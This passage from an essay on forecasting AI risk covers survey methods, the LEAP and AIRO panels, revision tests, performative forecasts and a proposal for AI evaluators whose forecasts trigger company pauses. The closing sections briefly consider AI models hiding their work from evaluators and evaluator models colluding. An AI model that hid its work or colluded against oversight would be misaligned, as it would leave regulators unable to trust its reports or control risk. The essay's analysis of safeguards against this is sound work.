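An event that would raise the estimate to 90% is of little use if it has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. McCaslin and colleagues therefore use a measure called value of information, which combines the size of the update with the event's probability. According to eight superforecasters, the questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The sample was small, and the method took a lot of work.

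Even good questions may not reduce disagreement between opposing sides. If the event happened, a sceptic who started at 0.12% and accepted the same probabilities of 30% and 5% would rise only to 0.7%, and the gap between the sceptic and the experts would grow from 17 to 54 percentage points. Participants in the 2023 project expected one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides when it resolves in 2030.

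The forecast of the early event can be scored as usual, but the 30% and 5% can't, because nobody can observe which path humanity is on. A high value of information therefore shows that an event would change forecasters' minds, without showing that the change would be justified. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether people update as they said they would. This would test their consistency, but people who started from a bad estimate could still pass.

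AI forecasters could cheaply fill in large trees of conditional questions, but they may be less accurate on these than on ordinary questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still considered the systems worse than top superforecasters.

### A vote by a future panel

Experts can vote later to settle some questions that have no agreed measure. LEAP used this method for a question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The forecast can then be scored, but only against what experts believe in 2030, which may be wrong.

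The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), covered the views of 339 experts. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of panellists would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report's main text presented this as a different claim, that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

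The blogger titotal explained the mistake after another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed it. The report had mixed up three questions:

- **What the main text reported:** the probability that progress will be rapid.
- **What a footnote seemed to describe:** the probability that the panel will choose "rapid".
- **What the survey asked:** the percentage of panellists who will choose "rapid".

An expert's forecast of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" can be far from the probability that the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks 85% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it otherwise. If the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share of votes is 35% (0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20). An expert with the same view of the panel who predicts a 23% share would give rapid progress only about a 5% chance. Another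 expert might be certain that progress won't be rapid and still predict 23%, because some panellists always disagree.

Nobody can recover the intended probabilities from the survey, since some respondents probably answered the wrong question. The scenario descriptions were three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

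The institute had defensible reasons for asking about votes. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without a vote nobody could score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still provide useful information by predicting the others' votes. Karger added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

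But one number can't show both what experts think will happen and how they expect the panel to vote. titotal recommends asking for the probability of each scenario, then asking separately how the panel will vote, both overall and if progress really is rapid. Readers would learn what the experts believe from the first answer, and the institute could score the prediction of the overall vote in 2030.

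## Repeating a forecast and comparing its editions

Readers of a recurring forecast look first for what has changed since the last edition, but a change in the estimate doesn't always mean that the risk has changed. If a panel gave some disaster a 4% chance last year and gives it 5% now, the risk may have gone up, as most readers will conclude. The panel may also have gained new members or reworded the question, and the deadline may be a year closer.

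### Fixed deadlines and rolling windows

A forecast with a fixed deadline covers the time up to a set date, such as the end of 2030, so each new edition covers a shorter period. A rolling forecast always covers the same length of time, such as the next 12 months.

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI-caused accident a 10% chance within five years and thinks it equally likely in each of them. That works out at 2.1% a year. If the accident doesn't happen and no relevant news arrives, later editions should look like this:

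| Years left | Fixed deadline | Rolling five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 10.0% |

The figures in the middle column fall every year even though the yearly risk stays the same. An unchanged forecast can also mislead. If the forecaster still says 10% with four years left, the implied yearly risk has risen from 2.1% to 2.6%.

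A year without the event is slight evidence that the yearly risk was lower than the forecaster thought, so the rolling forecast should usually fall a little too, though the effect is tiny for rare events.

Some published forecasts don't make clear which kind they are. MIT's summary of its survey of 272 experts gives catastrophe probabilities "over the next five years". The experts answered in autumn 2025, so their five years end in autumn 2030, but someone reading the page in December 2026 could easily think the period ends in late 2031.

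### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, has run since June 2025 and is due to continue for at least three years. Tetlock and Karger count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

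A survey of five or six questions goes out roughly every month, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI catastrophe, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. The institute therefore gives their answers less weight, though this made little difference to the results.

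In the May and June 2026 survey on risk, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance of a major AI-driven harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

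The Forecasting Research Institute asked other questions under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
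|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute sums up the catastrophe figures as a fivefold increase under rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

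The median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even with rapid AI progress. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. From the 2025 total, the forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year until 2031 in the slow scenario and about 22% in the rapid one. But experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031 under rapid progress.

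Because LEAP changes its theme each month, it covers many topics but seldom returns to one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey, which was about benefits such as longer lives. The institute plans to repeat earlier questions from the second year on. Until it repeats the catastrophe question, the figures above show forecasts at only one point in time.

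### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO) in September 2026 and repeats its questions every week. It can do so because the forecasters are AI models. Each model picks its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

The panel consists of the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

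On 10 September 2026, the median probability of a global catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the median probabilities over the first three periods were 0.04%, 1.1% and 8.5%. The models' forecasts differed a good deal, with the probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 at 1.5% for Opus 5 and 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

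AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. The models forecast that the top score on the capabilities index would reach 176 by March 2027. If the score is assumed to be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the models' probability of catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42 for the group as a whole.

LEAP's experts had answered a similar catastrophe question three months earlier, without any assumption about AI progress. They gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The two sets of numbers come from different forecasters, so combining them into one series would wrongly suggest that the estimated risk by 2050 had tripled over the summer.

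### Yearly rates

Converting both series into yearly rates makes them easier to compare. By AIRO's figures, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 99.99% for the first year and 99.53% up to the end of 2030. The chance of getting safely through the 3.3 years in between is therefore 0.9953/0.9999, or 99.54%. Spread evenly, that is

1 − 0.9954^(1/3.3) = 0.14% a year.

The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

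| Implied yearly risk of AI catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts | LEAP, slow progress | LEAP, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| From then to the end of 2030 (LEAP: from June 2026) | 0.14% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.11% |

For the two decades after 2030, the AI models' general forecast is higher than the experts' forecast that assumes rapid progress. This is hard to see in the cumulative figures.

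Calculating these rates means assuming that the risk is constant within each period, which is unrealistic. It also means treating the medians as one forecaster's consistent view, although the median may come from different models at different horizons.

AIRO's jump from 0.01% to 0.14% is odd. If the risk rose smoothly from the first year, it would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year to reach 0.47% by the end of 2030. It would then be about 0.5% a year, and would have to fall to average 0.29% over the next 20 years. The models may be forecasting a few especially dangerous years around 2030, but it seems at least as likely that they forecast each horizon separately, without being required to make the forecasts consistent.

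We can apply the same method to LEAP's major harm event by multiplying the 62% by the experts' forecasts of when the event would happen. The implied risk is about 3% a year through 2031, 5% a year from 2032 to 2035, and 4% a year after that.

### Breaks in a series

The result can change when different people answer, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 80 panellists put a risk at 1% and 20 put it at 10%, for an average of 2.8%. If half of the first group leaves, the average rises to 4%. The median stays at 1%, which is a good reason for LEAP to report medians for most questions, though a median can also jump when a panel is evenly split.

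The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third.

The simplest remedy is to compare only the people who answered both times. LEAP did this when it first repeated a question, in April and May 2026. It asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those the same people gave nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

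These participants did change their minds, but not all in the same direction. Of the participants, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. Comparing the same people also has drawbacks, since those who stay may differ from those who leave, and a panel recruited in 2025 will miss people who enter the field later. It is better to recruit some new members every year and publish two results, one for all participants and one for those who answered both editions.

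AIRO's rules require its panel to change whenever a better model comes out. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2, for example, would normally replace Fable 5.1. Suppose the four models' forecasts for 2050 were 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5% (the middle two are invented). If a new model forecasts 7% and replaces the one at 1.5%, the median rises from 6% to 6.75%. If it instead forecasts 1.5% and replaces the one at 5.5%, the median falls to 4%.

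When a new panel replaces an old one, both should answer for a few weeks. If their forecasts differ by 0.75 points in the same week, that much of the change is due to the replacement. The new panel may be the better forecaster, in which case its figure is the one to use, but the difference is not evidence that the world became more dangerous that week. Running both panels depends on companies keeping old models available.

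**New wording and background.** The confusion over LEAP's 23% figure shows how much a change of wording can change what people think they are answering. The background information printed beside a question can also affect their forecasts. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, it told people that the current share was 2%, and the median forecast was 18%. The 2% came from an early version of a study, and the revised version gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If LEAP asks again with the higher baseline, forecasts may well rise because people start from a higher number.

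Organisers can avoid most of this by keeping a core set of questions and their background information unchanged between editions. When a correction is unavoidable, they can randomly give half the panel the old version and half the new one, then publish the difference between the two groups' forecasts.

**New benchmarks.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updates its AI timelines about every quarter. One milestone it forecasts is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In an early 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The first reason listed was a switch to a new version of METR's time-horizon benchmark, and another was data from newly tested models. The revision therefore reflected both a change in how AI progress was measured and new evidence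 about that progress.

The next edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed both the model and the evidence again. The dates got only slightly earlier, but the two changes could have had large, opposite effects. Running the old model on the new data, and then the new model on the same data, would separate those effects. The update was late partly because the group took time to document its changes, which seems worth the delay.

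News can arrive in the middle of an edition. LEAP's April–May survey also asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, which looks much bolder if given in April than on 10 May. A shorter survey window would help, as would reporting the answers from before and after METR's result separately.

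Incident counts can rise because of better reporting or more use. An edition should therefore print the search effort beside any count of incidents. If a company finds 30 incidents in one million transcripts and 60 in three million the next year, the count has doubled but the rate has fallen by a third. To account for growth in use, the edition should also print the rate per million uses next to the total.

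A published log of changes can show all of this in one place. In the following invented example, a forecast for the end of 2031 rises from 10% to 11% in a year.

| Step | Probability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 10.0% | |
| Same yearly risk, one year less to run | 8.1% | −1.9 |
| Old panel, old wording, asked again | 9.3% | +1.2 |
| Old panel, new wording | 9.8% | +0.5 |
| New panel, new wording | 11.0% | +1.2 |

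Only the third row shows people changing their minds about the risk. Their estimate of the yearly risk rose from 2.1% to about 2.4%. That is a larger change than the headline suggests, and most of the headline figure's movement had other causes.

### Testing revisions before anything resolves

Even genuine changes of mind can be unreasonable. If a forecaster says 20% today and fully expects to say 30% next month, they already have a reason to say 30%. A sensible forecaster therefore can't predict their future changes from what they know now, including their own earlier changes. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

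It can still be right for a forecast to drift. In the first table, the five-year forecast fell from 10% to 8.1% after a quiet year. At the outset, there was a 97.9% chance of that fall and a 2.1% chance that the accident would happen and send the forecast to 100%. Weighted by those chances, the two outcomes average 10%, the original forecast. Anyone who looks only at quiet years will see a predictable decline and may wrongly accuse the forecaster of being slow to update.

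*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives a second test, which compares how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much the forecaster learns. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sensible forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

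A forecast of whether two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%, so its initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

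The proof takes one line. If a forecast moves from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

A sensible forecaster's p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

In one hypothetical series that fails, the question is whether a government will order a company to withdraw an AI model by the end of the year.

| Edition | Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
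|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | | 0.25 |
| February | 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| March | 20% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| April | 90% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| May | 20% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| June | 90% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Total movement is 2.12, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.16. Augenblick and Rabin show that a sensible forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a movement of about 2.07, so this series alone raises serious doubts about how the forecaster is updating. The forecaster has probably treated each month's headlines as decisive and then forgotten them.

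Whether or not the order came, the swings would make the average Brier score 0.10 worse than if every edition had given 60%, the average of the six forecasts.

Most failures are less obvious and show up only across many questions. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others, so a programme could tell individual forecasters about the habit. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by roughly the justified amount once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

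A forecast can move too much because forecasters overreact to news or neglect what they knew before, and too little because they underreact or cling to a first impression. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. Forecasters writing a weekly bulletin seem especially prone to overreaction, since they mostly have weak evidence to report.

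For quantities such as FBI losses, *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) gives a related test for the whole distribution. It also uses only the revisions, so nobody has to wait for the outcome.

Researchers have begun to apply such tests to AI forecasters. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses questions from Metaculus and Polymarket to check whether a language model's current probability predicts its next change. If high probabilities tend to rise further, the model is entrenching its view, and if they tend to fall, it is overreacting.

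However, random variation can produce a false alarm, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains. Suppose a model's underlying forecast stays at 20% all year, but its weekly answers scatter around that with a standard deviation of five points. Each weekly change then adds an average of 0.005 (2 × 0.05²) to movement, or 0.26 over a year. The initial uncertainty was only 0.16, so the model would look erratic even though its underlying forecast never changed. Averaging ten runs each week would cut the false movement to about 0.026.

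The test is practically useless for very small probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only for data with a total movement of at least 3. If AIRO's forecast for 2030 switched between 0.3% and 0.6% every week, each change would add 0.000009 to the total, and reaching 3 would take more than 6,000 years. A programme has to run the test on more likely events, such as smaller incidents, and hope that its forecasters revise their catastrophe estimates with the same care.

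The test also needs fixed deadlines. A 12-month forecast issued in March and another issued in June cover different periods, so the difference between them isn't a revision of one belief. A forecaster who knows nothing can still pass, for example by saying 50% until the day the question resolves.

### A minimal edition

A quarterly bulletin could meet most of these requirements with 18 questions. Twelve core questions, two from each of the six classes of claim about AI risk, would stay the same for three years. The other six would rotate, so that the bulletin could cover a new hacking tool or a pending law without changing the core.

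Forecasters would answer each core question for the next six months, the next 12 months, and the time up to the end of 2030. The six-month forecast can be scored two editions later, the 12-month forecast shows whether the danger is growing, and the 2030 forecast allows the revision test. The bulletin would print the implied yearly rate beside the 12-month and 2030 forecasts. Because 12-month windows in quarterly editions overlap, a single accident could produce a "yes" in four of them, and anyone who scores the bulletin should treat those four answers as one event.

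Each edition would open with a review of the last one. For every resolved question, the review would give the forecast, the outcome, the score, and the score of a simple reference such as the base rate. It would also list any questions the judges annulled. Readers would see how the forecasters had done before seeing any new forecasts, and the authors couldn't omit a bad forecast without readers noticing.

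The new forecasts would come next, and the report would break down each change as in the log above and say whether it could be chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports whether a change could be chance for Metaculus's contest between AI systems and professional forecasters. The AI team's score relative to the professionals improved from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer, where zero means a tie. Wilson reports that the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.784) and describes it as no clear change.

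The workload is manageable. At the pace of LEAP's experts, 18 questions would take each expert about two hours and 25 minutes. At LEAP's rates, a panel of 50 experts would cost about $27,000 per edition, excluding prizes and staff. AI models could answer the same core questions every week between editions.

AI may change too fast for a frozen core of questions. For example, a question about reaching three hours by the end of the year would have been settled within weeks by METR's May result. Open-ended measures stay useful longer than fixed targets, so the core questions should be about how high a score will be rather than whether it will pass some level. If a measure becomes useless, its replacement should run alongside it for at least two editions.

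The first edition should include a few questions that resolve within three months, so that the second edition can open with their scores.

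## Forecasts that change the outcome, and forecasters with a stake

A risk bulletin is useful only if somebody acts on it, and acting on a forecast can make it wrong. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts.

Suppose a forecaster warns that hackers have a 30% chance of breaking into a hospital group's records this year, which is accurate at the time. The group reads the warning and repairs the weakness, which cuts the risk to 5%, and no break-in happens. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09, while a rival who had privately written down 5% gets 0.0025 (lower is better). The forecaster gets the worse score even though, if a break-in would have cost $4 million, the warning saved the hospitals $1 million on average, before the cost of repairs.

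Sometimes no published forecast can match the true risk. Suppose the group makes repairs only if the published forecast is at least 10%, and repairs cut the risk from 30% to 5%. A forecaster who knows this gets the best expected score by publishing exactly 10%, which isn't the true risk in either case. That forecast has an expected score of 0.05, compared with 0.11 for publishing 30%.

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

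### One forecast for each action

The usual remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each action people might take. The forecaster gives a 5% chance of a break-in if the group makes repairs by 1 March and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Both numbers can be right whatever the group decides.

The drawback is that only one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored. If the group makes the repairs, nobody learns whether the 30% forecast for no repairs was right, and the forecaster could have said 90% without being caught. If hospitals heeded every warning, even a thousand of these forecasts wouldn't expose a forecaster who always exaggerated the danger of doing nothing.

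The remedy also requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the action it names. This condition fails if hackers read the bulletin and learn which hospitals are weak. Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid forecasts in Germany and Poland that kept to horizons too short for new health measures to have much effect.

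### Forecasters who steer the decision

Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new reason to lie, because they can influence which forecast gets scored. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a ministry must choose between two security projects, whose true chances of success are 50% and 25%. It picks the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sends it to the first project and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives the first project only 20% sends the ministry to the second, worse project, but expects a better score of 0.19 because the outcome is easier to predict.

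Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. If the decision-maker might respond to forecasts in any way at all, practically no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts, even about the action that is taken.

Randomising some decisions helps only if the scoring also changes. The ministry could follow the forecasts nine times in ten and pick the other project one time in ten. The organisers would then divide each score by the probability that the ministry would choose that project, so scores for rarely chosen projects count for more.

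| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Honest: 50% and 25% | Steering: 20% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry always follows the forecasts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| One choice in ten is random, ordinary scores | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| One choice in ten is random, weighted scores | 0.44 | 0.53 |

With randomisation alone, a forecaster still gets a better score by lying. Weighting the scores makes honesty the better strategy, because the false 20% is tested often enough and each test counts heavily enough. The method works only if every action has some chance of being chosen and the organisers know that chance. Weighted scores are also noisy, because the score for an action with a 1% chance of being chosen is multiplied by 100.

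Another method compares forecasts with how often repeated cases succeed and subtracts the gap that luck alone would produce. This removes the reward for steering people towards predictable projects. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, and it can't test forecasts for actions nobody takes.

A ministry could also pay the forecaster according to how well the ministry's decision turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the forecaster to gain by causing a worse decision. The ministry would have to choose whichever action the forecasts favour and know the minimum difference in value between the actions. A ministry that already knew that difference for AI safeguards would need less help from forecasters.

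For AI risk, weighting looks the most practical of the three. A regulator that can't inspect every company would lose little by choosing some inspections by lottery, but it shouldn't approve a dangerous model by lottery to improve its forecasters' incentives.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a government's action would achieve. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 AI companies. Twenty are careless and have a 40% chance of a serious incident each year, and 80 are careful and have a 5% chance. Auditing a company halves its risk. If the regulator audits the 20 careless companies, their risk falls to 20%, which is still higher than the 5% risk at the companies it didn't audit.

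A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of an incident at an audited company and 5% at an unaudited one is perfectly calibrated. But a minister who concluded from this that audits quadruple the risk would abolish them, when in fact they halve it. Carelessness is a confounder, because careless companies are more likely both to be audited and to have an incident. If the regulator instead used a lottery to audit half of the careless companies and half of the careful ones, the incident rate would be 6% with an audit and 12% without, and comparing the two would give the true effect.

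In Alexander's political example, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue after it takes office. So "If the opposition wins, the economy will probably be bad" can be a good forecast even if the opposition's policies do no harm. The same caution applies to LEAP's higher catastrophe forecasts under rapid AI progress, since a world with rapid progress may differ from a slower one in other ways, such as how well governments keep up.

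Forecasters can get closer to a causal claim by adding conditions, for example by giving separate forecasts for careless and careful companies. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI. Adding conditions works only if they include the important confounders.

So far the evidence on AI forecasters is discouraging. They did poorly on conditional questions in a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year ago, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. Experts told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement, but they wouldn't guess whether current systems are better or worse at conditional forecasting than an average smart person. Several forecasting companies already offer it as a feature. To measure causal forecasting, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a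 saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ. They can't do this with real events. Nobody yet knows whether systems that do well in the game will also do well at forecasting the effects of regulation.

### Forecasting an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey on biological weapons, shows what conditional forecasts can offer and how hard they are to interpret. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

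The median expert gave a 0.3% chance. The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI reached some capability by early 2026. In one of them, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. For that scenario, the median expert forecast 1.5%, five times the baseline, and the generalists answered similarly.

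Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' risk estimate should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. An expert who gives those two numbers must think the condition has at most a 20% chance of holding (0.3/1.5), so learning that it holds should raise the estimate a lot. But experts who thought the test was very hard may have pictured a system much more capable in general than o3. They would then have seen the score more as a sign of danger than as a cause of it, and a pass by a weaker system would justify a smaller increase.

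A later survey fits that explanation. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the test by then. The respondents differed, and the event was slightly broader because $1 trillion in damage also counted, so the comparison is only suggestive.

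Experts in the first survey also forecast the risk with safeguards in place. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards), and major economies required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that is a difference of 850 expected deaths a year. The safeguards may not account for all of this difference, since a world that adopts them may also be better at containing outbreaks. Still, because the forecasts cover specific measures, they are more useful to a minister than a single risk figure.

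### Checking part of the chain

Nobody can run the 2028 epidemic with and without AI, but researchers can test some of the steps that lead to it. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts of the share who would complete all three core tasks:

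| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two results weren't significantly different, so the trial found no sign that AI helped. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, found that AI greatly improved novices' written protocols. Knowing what to do in a laboratory evidently isn't enough to be able to do it. But only about nine people succeeded in the whole trial, and the models it used are now well over a year old.

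Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said what they would forecast if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and the median answer was 0.7%.

This approach is a good model for forecasting other AI risks. The forecast of the trial's result is scored within months, and everyone can see whether forecasters revise their forecasts as they said they would. The last step, estimating how laboratory skill affects the risk of epidemics, still depends on judgement.

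### Letting a forecast trigger a pause

Abaluck proposes giving forecasts legal force. AI systems called evaluators would get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would estimate the probability of specific disasters one, three, six and 12 months ahead, assuming the company continued as planned. If the probability crossed a set threshold, the company would have to pause development while people carried out an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

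The proposal rests on three premises. Rules that apply only after a model has shown a dangerous ability may take effect too late. Companies take too much risk because they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. And AI systems with inside information can forecast the danger well enough to justify stopping a company's work.

The third premise is the weakest, and Abaluck wants it tested before anyone relies on it. Evaluators would first have to beat public forecasts on questions that resolve soon, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and how much AI can speed up the training of other AI. Superforecasters would supplement the evaluators until the evaluators proved as good. These checks would show whether inside information helps with ordinary questions, but they couldn't validate a forecast of what would have happened without the pause, because nobody could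 observe that outcome once the pause took place.

As further safeguards, Abaluck proposes running the evaluators in a secure environment without outbound network access. Only probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator would leave it. Several models from different developers would forecast independently, and companies wouldn't know which models were used, to make collusion harder.

Abaluck acknowledges that a trigger gives companies a reason to hide evidence. Suppose a research note would push the forecast over the threshold and cause a pause that costs the company $1 billion. If investigators have a 20% chance of discovering that the company hid the note, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to make hiding it unprofitable. Abaluck proposes audits, large fines, loss of the right to train or release models, and criminal liability.

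Penalties of that size might deter a company from deleting notes, but they won't make researchers write them. Staff who know that an evaluator reads everything may discuss worrying results in person instead of writing them down. An AI model could also hide its work from the evaluators, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this.

Forecasts near the threshold would come under pressure as well. If the threshold were 5%, the difference between 4.9% and 5.1% could be worth billions, and companies would learn what kind of documentation reassures an evaluator. Random variation could also cause false alarms, especially if the headline is the highest of several risks, as Abaluck suggests it might be. If each of ten risks independently had a 2% chance of crossing its threshold by accident in a given week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week would be about 18%.

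Abaluck calls a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable but doesn't set a threshold. A 10% trigger would be a thousand times AIRO's 12-month figure of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe. A 0.02% trigger would require forecasters to distinguish that probability from 0.01%, which nobody has shown they can do.

Starting with a trigger for inspections would be better. An inspection costs a company far less than a pause, so the company has less reason to hide evidence, and a false alarm does little damage. Inspections would also produce findings that could help score the evaluators. But an inspection may be too slow if the danger is real and close.

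### Companies that forecast their own risks

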